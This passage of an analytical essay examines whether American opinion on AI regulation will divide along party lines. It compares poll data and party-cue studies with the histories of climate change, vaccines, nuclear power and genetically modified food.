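### Evidence from other issues

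In a randomized experiment by Politico and Public First in December 2025, the median Trump supporter was willing to accept about $65 more a month in taxes for a bill he endorsed, according to Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes*. His opponents would give up about $33 a month in savings to oppose him. On some measures, his effect was more than double that of other Republican lawmakers. If endorsements affected opinion on AI in the same way, the president's position would influence Republicans more than the opposing views of their party's candidates.

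*Do voters follow?* studies a new issue in Norway that is closer to AI in one respect, because the party cues came from a real policy dispute. People were interviewed four times before, during and after the government's 2014 proposal to ban street begging. Party cues had modest effects. When one party changed its position, its voters did not automatically follow, and supporters of different parties tended to move in the same direction. In the Danish panel, by contrast, the public divided along party lines.

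Ma and Miles (2025) ran experiments that randomized the parties' positions on a hypothetical trade agreement. Party cues mainly lowered support, which fell significantly when people learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it.

The size of cue effects varies substantially from study to study, as Tappin (2023) emphasizes in *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, so no single issue can be used to forecast their size for AI. One cause of the variation is how much people know about the policy. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay 2026) reports two large experiments in which giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, while getting them to think harder did not. This suggests cues on AI could be strong for now, since only 24% of the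 people who read no statement in Battiston and colleagues' experiment knew that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction.

### The registered trial on AI and polarization

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang 2026), a trial focused on identity and registered in August 2026, planned to recruit 600 to 800 people and first ask what consequences they expect from AI. One group would then reflect on experiences they associate with an economic group, another on experiences they associate with a cultural group, and a third would do neither. All participants would divide $100 among four organizations that deal with different effects of AI, and answer questions about inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination.

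The trial does not tell participants any party's position, so it will not measure the effect of party cues. It could help explain why the party gap is wide on some of AI's effects and narrow on others, if thinking about class and thinking about culture lead the same people to different priorities. Wang scheduled the trial to end on November 1, 2026, and has not posted results.

Its sample of 800 people can reliably detect only large effects. It has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.49 standard deviations between two identity groups' reactions. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, that would be about 25 percentage points, as large as the widest party gaps on AI regulation.

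### One cue and years of campaigning

Most experiments measure opinion minutes after the cue. *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment* describes how little researchers knew about whether the effect outlasts the survey. Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of their respondents about two months later and found no remaining differences between the groups. If the four groups were still about equal in size, the margin of error for the difference between any two was roughly 5 points. The follow-up could probably have detected an effect as large as the pessimistic statement's original one, but not an effect half that size. Trump's election also took place between the two surveys.

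A campaign repeats its message, which could make a small effect last. The parties' ratings of AI companies in the Axios Harris poll (also reported by The Washington Times, 2026) moved apart at about the pace of a campaign. In the daily measurements of *Support for AI Development*, support fell over time and the trend differed significantly between the parties. Neither series isolates the effect of what leaders said from that of other events, but both show changes that a ten-minute experiment could not reproduce.

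Experiments can also exaggerate the effect of party cues. Every participant reads the cue, whereas in September 2026 three in ten Republicans didn't know whether Trump put innovation or safety first. Experiments usually present one sponsor at a time, while voters hear from a president, a governor and a local candidate who may disagree. Someone who supports a bill because a trusted politician backs it may not change their view of AI, and may oppose the next similar bill.

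A longer experiment could address some of these problems. Half of a standing panel could receive a monthly summary of AI bills that states each party's position, while the other half receives the same summary without those positions. After a year, researchers could estimate the effect of repeated cues by comparing the gap between Democrats and Republicans in each half. The estimate would probably be too low, because people in both halves would also learn the parties' positions from the news.

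## AI compared with climate change, vaccines and nuclear power

Party predicts Americans' views on climate policy far better than their views on AI regulation. In a March 2026 Pew survey, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans supported more US climate policy, a gap of 56 points, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). In an Annenberg survey a few months later, Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to say government had done too little to regulate AI. Party explains about 32% of the variation in answers on climate policy and 6% on AI regulation.

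Democrats and Republicans once held similar views on climate change. Dunlap, in *Climate-Change Views*, reported that in 1997, 46% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. Support for school vaccine requirements was similar in both parties until even more recently. Yam, Kikuchi and Pula (2025), in *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?*, reported a gap of 7 percentage points in 2019 and 34 in 2025. Republicans are more favorable than Democrats to nuclear power, by 74% to 46% in Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*

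### Matching the questions

The table below groups questions by the kind of opinion they measure, because comparing worry about one issue with support for a law on another would be misleading. Most of the climate figures come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* The phi values are calculated as if the parties were equal in size.

| Kind of opinion | Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Phi |
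|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Global warming will threaten my way of life | Gallup, March 2026 | 68% | 12% | +56 | 0.57 |
| Perceived risk | The measles vaccine has a high risk of side effects | Pew, October 2025 | 9% | 20% | −11 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | More concerned than excited about AI | Pew, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 | 0.01 |
| Catastrophic risk | Climate change is a likely cause of human extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 56% | 12% | +44 | 0.46 |
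| Catastrophic risk | AI is a likely cause of human extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 12% | 18% | −6 | −0.08 |
| Catastrophic risk | Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, spring 2026 | 52% | 48% | +4 | 0.04 |
| Policy | The US should do more about climate change | Pew, March 2026 | 87% | 31% | +56 | 0.57 |
| Policy | Schools should require the measles vaccine | Pew, October 2025 | 86% | 52% | +34 | 0.37 |
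| Policy | Favor the use of nuclear energy | Gallup, March 2025 | 46% | 74% | −28 | −0.29 |
| Policy | Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, summer 2026 | 80% | 58% | +22 | 0.24 |
| Policy | Support a bill requiring AI safety tests | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 72% | 72% | 0 | 0.00 |
| Trust | Medical scientists mostly follow the best evidence on childhood vaccines | Pew, October 2025 | 66% | 35% | +31 | 0.31 |
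| Trust | Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | Pew, February 2026 | 74% | 61% | +13 | 0.14 |

Gallup counts people who lean toward a party as independents here, so its partisan gaps would probably be somewhat narrower under Pew's method, which groups them with that party. The long-running questions on nuclear power are about support rather than danger, so nuclear power appears only under policy.

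The two extinction questions from August 2025 allow the most direct comparison, because the same people picked from the same list. The limit of three choices per person can't explain most of the 50-point difference between the two party gaps. About the same share of Americans believe in each danger. YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful* reports that a quarter of Americans think climate change is likely to cause human extinction, and 27% said the same of AI in another poll in 2026. Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to expect climate catastrophes.

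The party gap on climate change is as wide for risk as for policy, whereas the gap on vaccines is much wider for policy. Among Democrats, 92% agree that the benefits of the measles vaccine outweigh its risks, compared with 78% of Republicans. The gap on requiring the vaccine is more than twice as large as this 14-point difference. AI looks more like vaccines in this respect, because the parties hardly differ on how dangerous it is but differ moderately on whether government has done enough.

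Public opinion on climate change and other environmental issues once looked the same as opinion on AI. *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber 2013) cites a 1998 article by Stephen Klineberg and two colleagues, who found that liberals and conservatives were about equally worried about environmental problems but differed on questions about taxes, spending or regulation. Klineberg and his colleagues attributed the difference to the wording, because such questions also measure attitudes to government in general. The same objection applies to polls that ask whether there is "too little" regulation of AI.

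### How the climate gap grew

From the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, Democrats were only about 10 points more likely than Republicans to want more spending on environmental protection, according to Dunlap. The gap on climate change opened after 1997. Each cell below gives the percentages of Democrats and Republicans, then the party gap, with phi after the semicolon. The 1997 figures on the threat come from Science News' *(Political) party animals*.

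| Gallup question | 1997 | 2008 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effects have already begun | 46, 47 (−1; −0.01) | 76, 41 (+35; 0.36) | 82, 28 (+54; 0.54) |
| Warming will threaten my way of life | 31, 20 (+11; 0.13) | 50, 29 (+21; 0.21) | 68, 12 (+56; 0.57) |
| The news exaggerates the problem | 23, 34 (−11; −0.12) | 18, 59 (−41; −0.42) | 3, 71 (−68; −0.70) |

In 2001, Gallup found that 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans blamed human activity for global warming. By 2026 the figures were 90% and 28%, so the gap had grown from 20 to 62 percentage points.

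Guber used earlier Gallup polls to measure worry about six environmental problems, including global warming, air pollution and the loss of rainforests. She added up the answers on a scale from 0 to 18 and ran the same regression for 1990, 2000 and 2010. Party and ideology each had three steps, so the predicted difference between a liberal Democrat and a conservative Republican is:

difference = 2 × (party coefficient + ideology coefficient)

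| Year | Party coefficient | Ideology coefficient | Predicted difference | Variance explained by the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 1.0 | 2% |
| 2000 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 2.1 | 5% |
| 2010 | 0.96 | 1.27 | 4.5 | 16% |

The model also includes age, education, income, race and gender, so party and ideology account for only part of the variance shown in the last column. Without controls, Democrats, independents and Republicans expressed almost the same level of worry about each problem in 1990.

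In *Polarisation of Climate and Environmental Attitudes in the United States, 1973-2022*, Smith, Bognar and Mayer (2024) compare how far each party moved on Gallup's question about whether the effects of climate change have begun. Democrats moved more between 1997 and 2008, when the share who believed this rose by 30 points and the Republican share fell by 6. Republicans have moved more since then, with their share falling by 13 points while the Democratic share rose by only 6.

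The share of all adults who said the effects of climate change had begun rose from 48% in 1997 to 61% in 2008. It was 61% again in 2026, although the party gap had grown by 19 points since 2008. In their research review *Climate Change*, Egan and Mullin (2017) describe the same combination of stable overall opinion and growing polarization. They say communications from elites had increased the polarization.

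### Whether leaders' cues came first

McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*, tested for growing division in ten annual Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010. Their regressions include a term that multiplies party by year:

log odds = a + b × party + c × year + d × (party × year) + controls

Democrats score higher on the party variable, so a positive *d* means the parties moved apart. It was positive and statistically significant for all four opinions examined: whether warming had begun, whether humans caused it, how much people worried about it and whether it threatened their way of life. The controls included education, income and religiosity.

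One explanation for the partisan divide over climate change is that voters took cues from elites. On this account, conservative foundations and think tanks, supported by oil and coal companies, began a coordinated campaign against climate science in the early 1990s. Republicans won Congress in 1994, and their leaders took up the same arguments. Voters then heard one message from scientists and Democrats and another from Republicans and conservative commentators.

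The order of events fits this account. Democrats and Republicans in Congress had differed modestly on environmental votes since 1970, and the difference became much more noticeable after the 1994 election. Democratic and Republican voters were still equally likely to believe in 1997 that warming had begun, but the gap had reached +11 by 2001. Leaders therefore divided several years before voters did. This doesn't prove that voters followed them, since something else may have affected both, and Gallup's polls didn't record what people had heard from politicians.

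McCright and Dunlap have indirect evidence that cues divide people. If cues do, the gap should be widest among those who receive the most information. The table pools all ten years and shows the share who said the effects of global warming had begun.

| Group | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No college degree | 59% | 40% | +19 |
| College degree | 79% | 45% | +34 |
| Understand the issue less than very well | 62% | 44% | +18 |
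| Understand the issue very well | 79% | 37% | +42 |

Republicans who claimed a very good understanding of global warming were the least likely to believe that it had begun. Guber found a similar pattern for worry in 2010 and concluded that people sort by party only as they learn where party leaders stand. But an earlier study she cites, by Jon Krosnick and colleagues, found that around the time of the 1997 Kyoto climate treaty, the parties divided most among people who said they knew little. Perhaps less informed people relied on party cues while the dispute was new, and better informed people absorbed those cues more thoroughly later. Pollsters could look for either pattern on AI by reporting party gaps separately for people who have heard a lot about it and people who have heard little.

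Researchers also disagree about which party's leaders mattered more. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) combined nearly 200 polls into a measure of climate skepticism, by quarter from 2001 to 2014 and by year from 1986. They compared it with party messages in news coverage, measured by computer. Cues from party elites, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in skepticism, including among Republicans. They also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans to test whether the cues affected skepticism. They explain this as a backlash, in which Republicans became skeptical partly because the warnings came from Democrats.

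The Breakthrough Institute argues that Republicans mostly heard about climate change from politicians they disliked, and that mainstream conservative media were more mixed than in the usual story of organized denial.

The yearly figures give the backlash account some support. The share of Republicans who said warming had begun was 49% in 2001 and still 46% in 2007, but fell to 29% by 2010. The steepest drop, 11 points, came between the 2008 and 2009 polls. John McCain, the Republican nominee in 2008, had supported limits on emissions, and Dunlap wondered at the time whether McCain's voters would move toward that position. They moved away from it after Barack Obama, a Democrat who wanted climate legislation, won the presidency. However, McCright and Dunlap point out that conservative groups and industry lobbyists stepped up their efforts in response to Obama, so the drop is consistent with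 both explanations. The deep recession could also have contributed.

Some divisions over science don't depend on political leaders. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of climate skepticism among conservatives but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. He also compared periods, countries and experimental groups with different numbers of ideological cues, and found that the cues strongly affected opinion on global warming. Religious beliefs could sustain a division over evolution without politicians' help, but AI has no equivalent, so cues probably matter more for AI than for evolution.

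### Vaccines

The partisan gap on Covid-19 vaccination opened earlier and much faster than the gap on childhood vaccines. In May 2020, before there was a vaccine, 79% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans told Pew they would definitely or probably get one, a gap of +14 (phi = 0.16). In February 2021, 83% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans had received a dose or planned to, which nearly doubled the gap to +27 (phi = 0.29).

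Republican leaders' positions don't fully explain the partisan gap in willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Trump's administration had paid for much of the vaccines' development, and Trump recommended vaccination after leaving office, yet Republicans remained more reluctant than Democrats. His endorsement may still have helped. In a 2021 experiment, Sophia Pink and four co-authors showed messages to 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans. Those who saw Republican leaders endorse the vaccine reported 7% higher intentions to get it than those who saw Democratic leaders endorse it. But by then people had heard months of conflicting messages about masks, lockdowns and mandates, which limited the effect a single endorsement could have.

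Childhood vaccines had decades of support from both parties. Pew asks whether schools should require healthy children to have the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, or whether parents should be able to refuse it even if that puts others at risk.

| Survey | Democrats for the requirement | Republicans for the requirement | Party gap | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | 83% | 79% | +4 | 0.05 |
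| October 2019 | 86% | 79% | +7 | 0.09 |
| March 2023 | 85% | 57% | +28 | 0.31 |
| October 2025 | 86% | 52% | +34 | 0.37 |

Republicans account for all the growth since 2019. Most of their change came between the 2019 survey, before the pandemic, and the 2023 survey, after it. This timing suggests that the dispute over Covid-19 vaccination spread to a requirement that had little to do with it. In this kind of sorting by association, an old issue becomes partisan because it resembles a new one.

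Republicans' trust in medical scientists declined as well. Yam and colleagues report that 34% of Republicans now think concern for children's health influences vaccine research most of the time, down 18 points since 2016. The share who think the best scientific evidence does so fell 13 points, to 35%. Republicans are about twice as likely as Democrats (45% and 22%) to think drug companies' interests influence the findings most of the time. Falling trust may have reduced support for the requirement, or people who turned against it may have lost trust in the scientists who defend it. The surveys can't establish which came first because each sampled different people.

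Question wording also affects the partisan gap on vaccines. In March 2025, a Harvard and de Beaumont Foundation poll asked whether parents "should be required" to vaccinate their children against preventable diseases to attend school. CIDRAP's *4 in 5 Americans support childhood vaccine requirements, poll finds* reports that 90% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans agreed, a gap of +22 (phi = 0.27). Pew's gap seven months later was 12 points wider, with a margin of error of about 6 points on the difference. Pew offered parental choice as the alternative to a requirement, while the Harvard poll offered only disagreement. Opponents in the Harvard poll also cited choice more often than safety as their reason.

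Attitudes to AI could split by party, as attitudes to vaccines did, if a bitter dispute over one use of AI changed how people see its other uses. Data centers are an obvious candidate for such a dispute. In March 2026, Gallup added their environmental impact to its list of environmental worries, and UPI (2026) reported that 46% of Americans worried about it a great deal, about as many as worried about global warming. More than half of Democrats worried a great deal, compared with at most 38% of Republicans, a gap of at least 13 points. When pollsters present AI as an environmental problem, answers reflect some of the existing party divide over the environment.

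### Nuclear power

Republicans have been more favorable to nuclear power than Democrats for at least two decades. Majorities of them have supported its use in every Gallup poll since 2001, while Democratic support has passed 50% only four times since 1994 and has never exceeded 54%. Three recent questions give gaps of very different sizes:

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
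| Favor the use of nuclear energy (Gallup, 2025) | 46% | 74% | −28 | −0.29 |
| Favor more nuclear power plants (Pew, 2025) | 52% | 69% | −17 | −0.17 |
| Put more emphasis on nuclear power (Gallup, 2026) | 42% | 52% | −10 | −0.10 |

Gallup's two questions also have different trends. The gap on the use of nuclear energy widened between 2023 and 2025 because Republican support rose from 62% to 74% while Democratic support stayed in the forties. On emphasis, Gallup (2026) found that Democratic support had risen from 32% in 2021 to 42%, while Republican support had edged up. If Republican support was about 50% in 2021, the gap has shrunk from roughly −18 to −10. Part of the difference may come from leaners, whom Gallup counted with the parties on emphasis but apparently not on use.

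Nuclear power is a useful comparison because each party has reasons to favor it and reasons to worry about it. Its very low carbon emissions appeal to people worried about the climate, and the large amounts of power it supplies from American plants appeal to people worried about energy supply. But the environmental movement has long opposed it because of accidents and radioactive waste, so an environmentally minded Democrat has reasons both to support and to oppose it. As climate change became a larger concern for Democrats, their support could recover without anyone changing their mind about waste.

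Voters have similarly mixed feelings about AI, so which party views it more favorably can depend on which of AI's effects are in the news. This may partly explain why the gap in AI concern moved from −14 to +1 in four years. The climate gap has never made a comparable move in the opposite direction.

The nuclear figures also fit poorly with the theory that partisan gaps come from leaders' disagreements. Gallup noted in 2023 that leaders of both parties favored nuclear energy and that the Biden administration had committed over $1 billion to keep plants open, yet voters still divided by party. Voters can evidently keep associating an issue with one party after the politicians who created that association are gone. If Democrats come to see AI as the project of Trump and a few rich companies, a later Democratic president who favors it might not change their minds quickly.

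Opinion on nuclear power has been moderately partisan for decades, but gender divides Americans on it more than party does. Pew Research Center found that 74% of men and 44% of women favor expanding nuclear power, a 30-point gap, nearly twice the one between the parties. Men are more supportive than women within both parties. Gender also predicted AI attitudes better than party did in Wisconsin's October 2025 survey.

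### Where the analogies hold and where they fail

The age of an issue is a poor guide to how partisan it will become. Global warming entered public debate in the summer of 1988, and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If those dates correspond, AI in late 2026 is where climate change was in 1992. On the climate timetable, the parties would still agree about AI in 2031 and be 35 points apart in 2042. But other gaps moved much faster:

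| Opinion | Period | Change in party gap | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a Covid-19 vaccine | May 2020 to February 2021 | +13 | 17 |
| Concern about AI | Summer 2023 to June 2025 | +14 | 7 |
| Measles vaccine requirement | October 2019 to March 2023 | +21 | 6 |
| Effects of warming have begun | 1997 to 2008 | +36 | 3 |
| Effects of warming have begun | 2008 to 2026 | +19 | 1 |

The partisan gap on AI concern has changed about twice as fast as the climate gap did in its fastest decade. So far, the change has only brought Republicans and Democrats to the same level of concern on Pew's question, and a rapid change does not necessarily lead to a wide gap in the opposite direction.

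Party positions on climate change were far clearer by 2008 than party positions on AI are now. By then, congressional scorecards showed what Dunlap called a chasm between the parties. Many voters still see no clear party divide on AI, which in this respect resembles climate change in the early 1990s.

Personal experience seems to slow partisan sorting less than one might expect. In March 2026, Gallup asked people whether their winter had been unusually warm or cold. Of those who said warm, 68% blamed human-caused climate change, compared with 45% of those who said cold, so people partly fit the weather to what they already believe. Worry about climate change rose by at least five points in each of three years when most Americans reported a warm winter, but the party gap kept growing. Covid-19 affected nearly every household in the country, yet a party gap over the pandemic opened within months.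 Using AI at work may keep opinions of its usefulness similar across parties, but few people expect to learn from experience whether it could cause a catastrophe.

AI regulation could be expensive for some of the richest companies in the world, just as climate policy threatened the central business of oil and coal companies. An industry with a lot to lose may help to start a partisan dispute, but the dispute can evidently grow without the industry's help. According to McCright and Dunlap, many fossil fuel companies stopped attacking climate science after the Kyoto conference in 1997, with ExxonMobil the main exception. The party gap among voters grew fastest in the following decade. Childhood vaccines also became a partisan issue, though no large industry campaigned against them.

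The analogy is weakest on trust in experts. Most scientists agreed about climate change and vaccines, so voters who distrusted scientists had a clear position to reject. In 2008, 56% of Republicans said that most scientists believed warming was occurring, but only 41% believed that its effects had begun, so at least 15% recognized the scientists' view without believing that the effects had begun. AI researchers disagree publicly about catastrophic risk, and many work for the companies that voters are asked to trust or distrust. Someone who distrusts experts could therefore reject either the warnings or the reassurances.

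### The case that AI is where climate change was in the early 1990s

Democrats and Republicans were almost equally worried about global warming in 1990, as they were about AI in 2025. In 1990 the parties already differed by about 10 points on environmental spending, and most independent polls on regulating AI find gaps at least that large. Guber's full model, which included ideology, explained 2% of the variation in environmental worry in 1990. Party alone explains less than 1% of the variation in concern about AI and about 6% of the variation in views on whether government has done too little. Americans may therefore be more divided by party on AI policy than they were on environmental policy in 1990.

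The next steps would also resemble the climate debate, with Democrats proposing new laws and a Republican president calling the backlash against AI a hoax, as skeptics once called climate change. If Merkley and Stecula are right that Republicans react against Democratic messages, prominent Democratic warnings about AI could make Republicans less worried even if no Republican leader said anything. Voters' opinions already line up with party more closely than in 1990, so it would take less to split them by party on AI.

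The small partisan gap on AI extinction risk is compatible with this view, because nine years after climate change became prominent, Democrats and Republicans were still almost equally likely to say that warming had begun.

### The case that AI may stay unsorted

The 10-point partisan gap on environmental spending lasted for more than two decades before it began to grow, and nobody in 1985 could have known whether it would widen or narrow. AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States* argues that this partisan divide was not inevitable, because environmentalism is more partisan in the United States now than in other countries or earlier in American history.

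The partisan gap on AI is also less stable than the gap on climate policy, which Pew has measured at 51 points or more for a decade, under Trump, Biden and Trump again. The gap on confidence in government to regulate AI reversed when the presidency changed hands. An opinion that depends on who is president may never become a lasting party position. Most Republicans also want more AI regulation even though Trump opposes binding rules, while only 31% of them want more climate policy.

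Opinion on genetically modified food did not divide by party, although the issue resembled climate change or vaccines in several ways. American farmers have planted modified crops on a large scale since the mid-1990s. Large companies had a lot at stake, activists campaigned for labels and bans, and scientific bodies called the food safe while much of the public disagreed. But neither party had taken up the issue, and in a 2016 Pew survey, 40% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans said that genetically modified foods were worse for people's health than other foods, a gap of +1 and a phi of 0.01.

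People remember climate change, vaccines and nuclear power as political disputes because the parties divided over them, so comparing AI with these issues exaggerates how likely it is to divide the parties too. Climate change is an especially extreme example. When Guber compared it with about a dozen other national problems in 2010, it had the widest party gap. In a 2023 Gallup poll that AI Impacts cites, whether to put the environment ahead of energy development tied for the widest party gap among 24 issues.

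A fair forecast of whether AI will divide the parties would start from a list of new technologies drawn up before anyone knew how the parties would react, and count how many divided them. Even within energy policy, the parties don't divide over everything. In the poll that found a 28-point gap on nuclear power, 38% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans worried a great deal about whether energy would be available and affordable.
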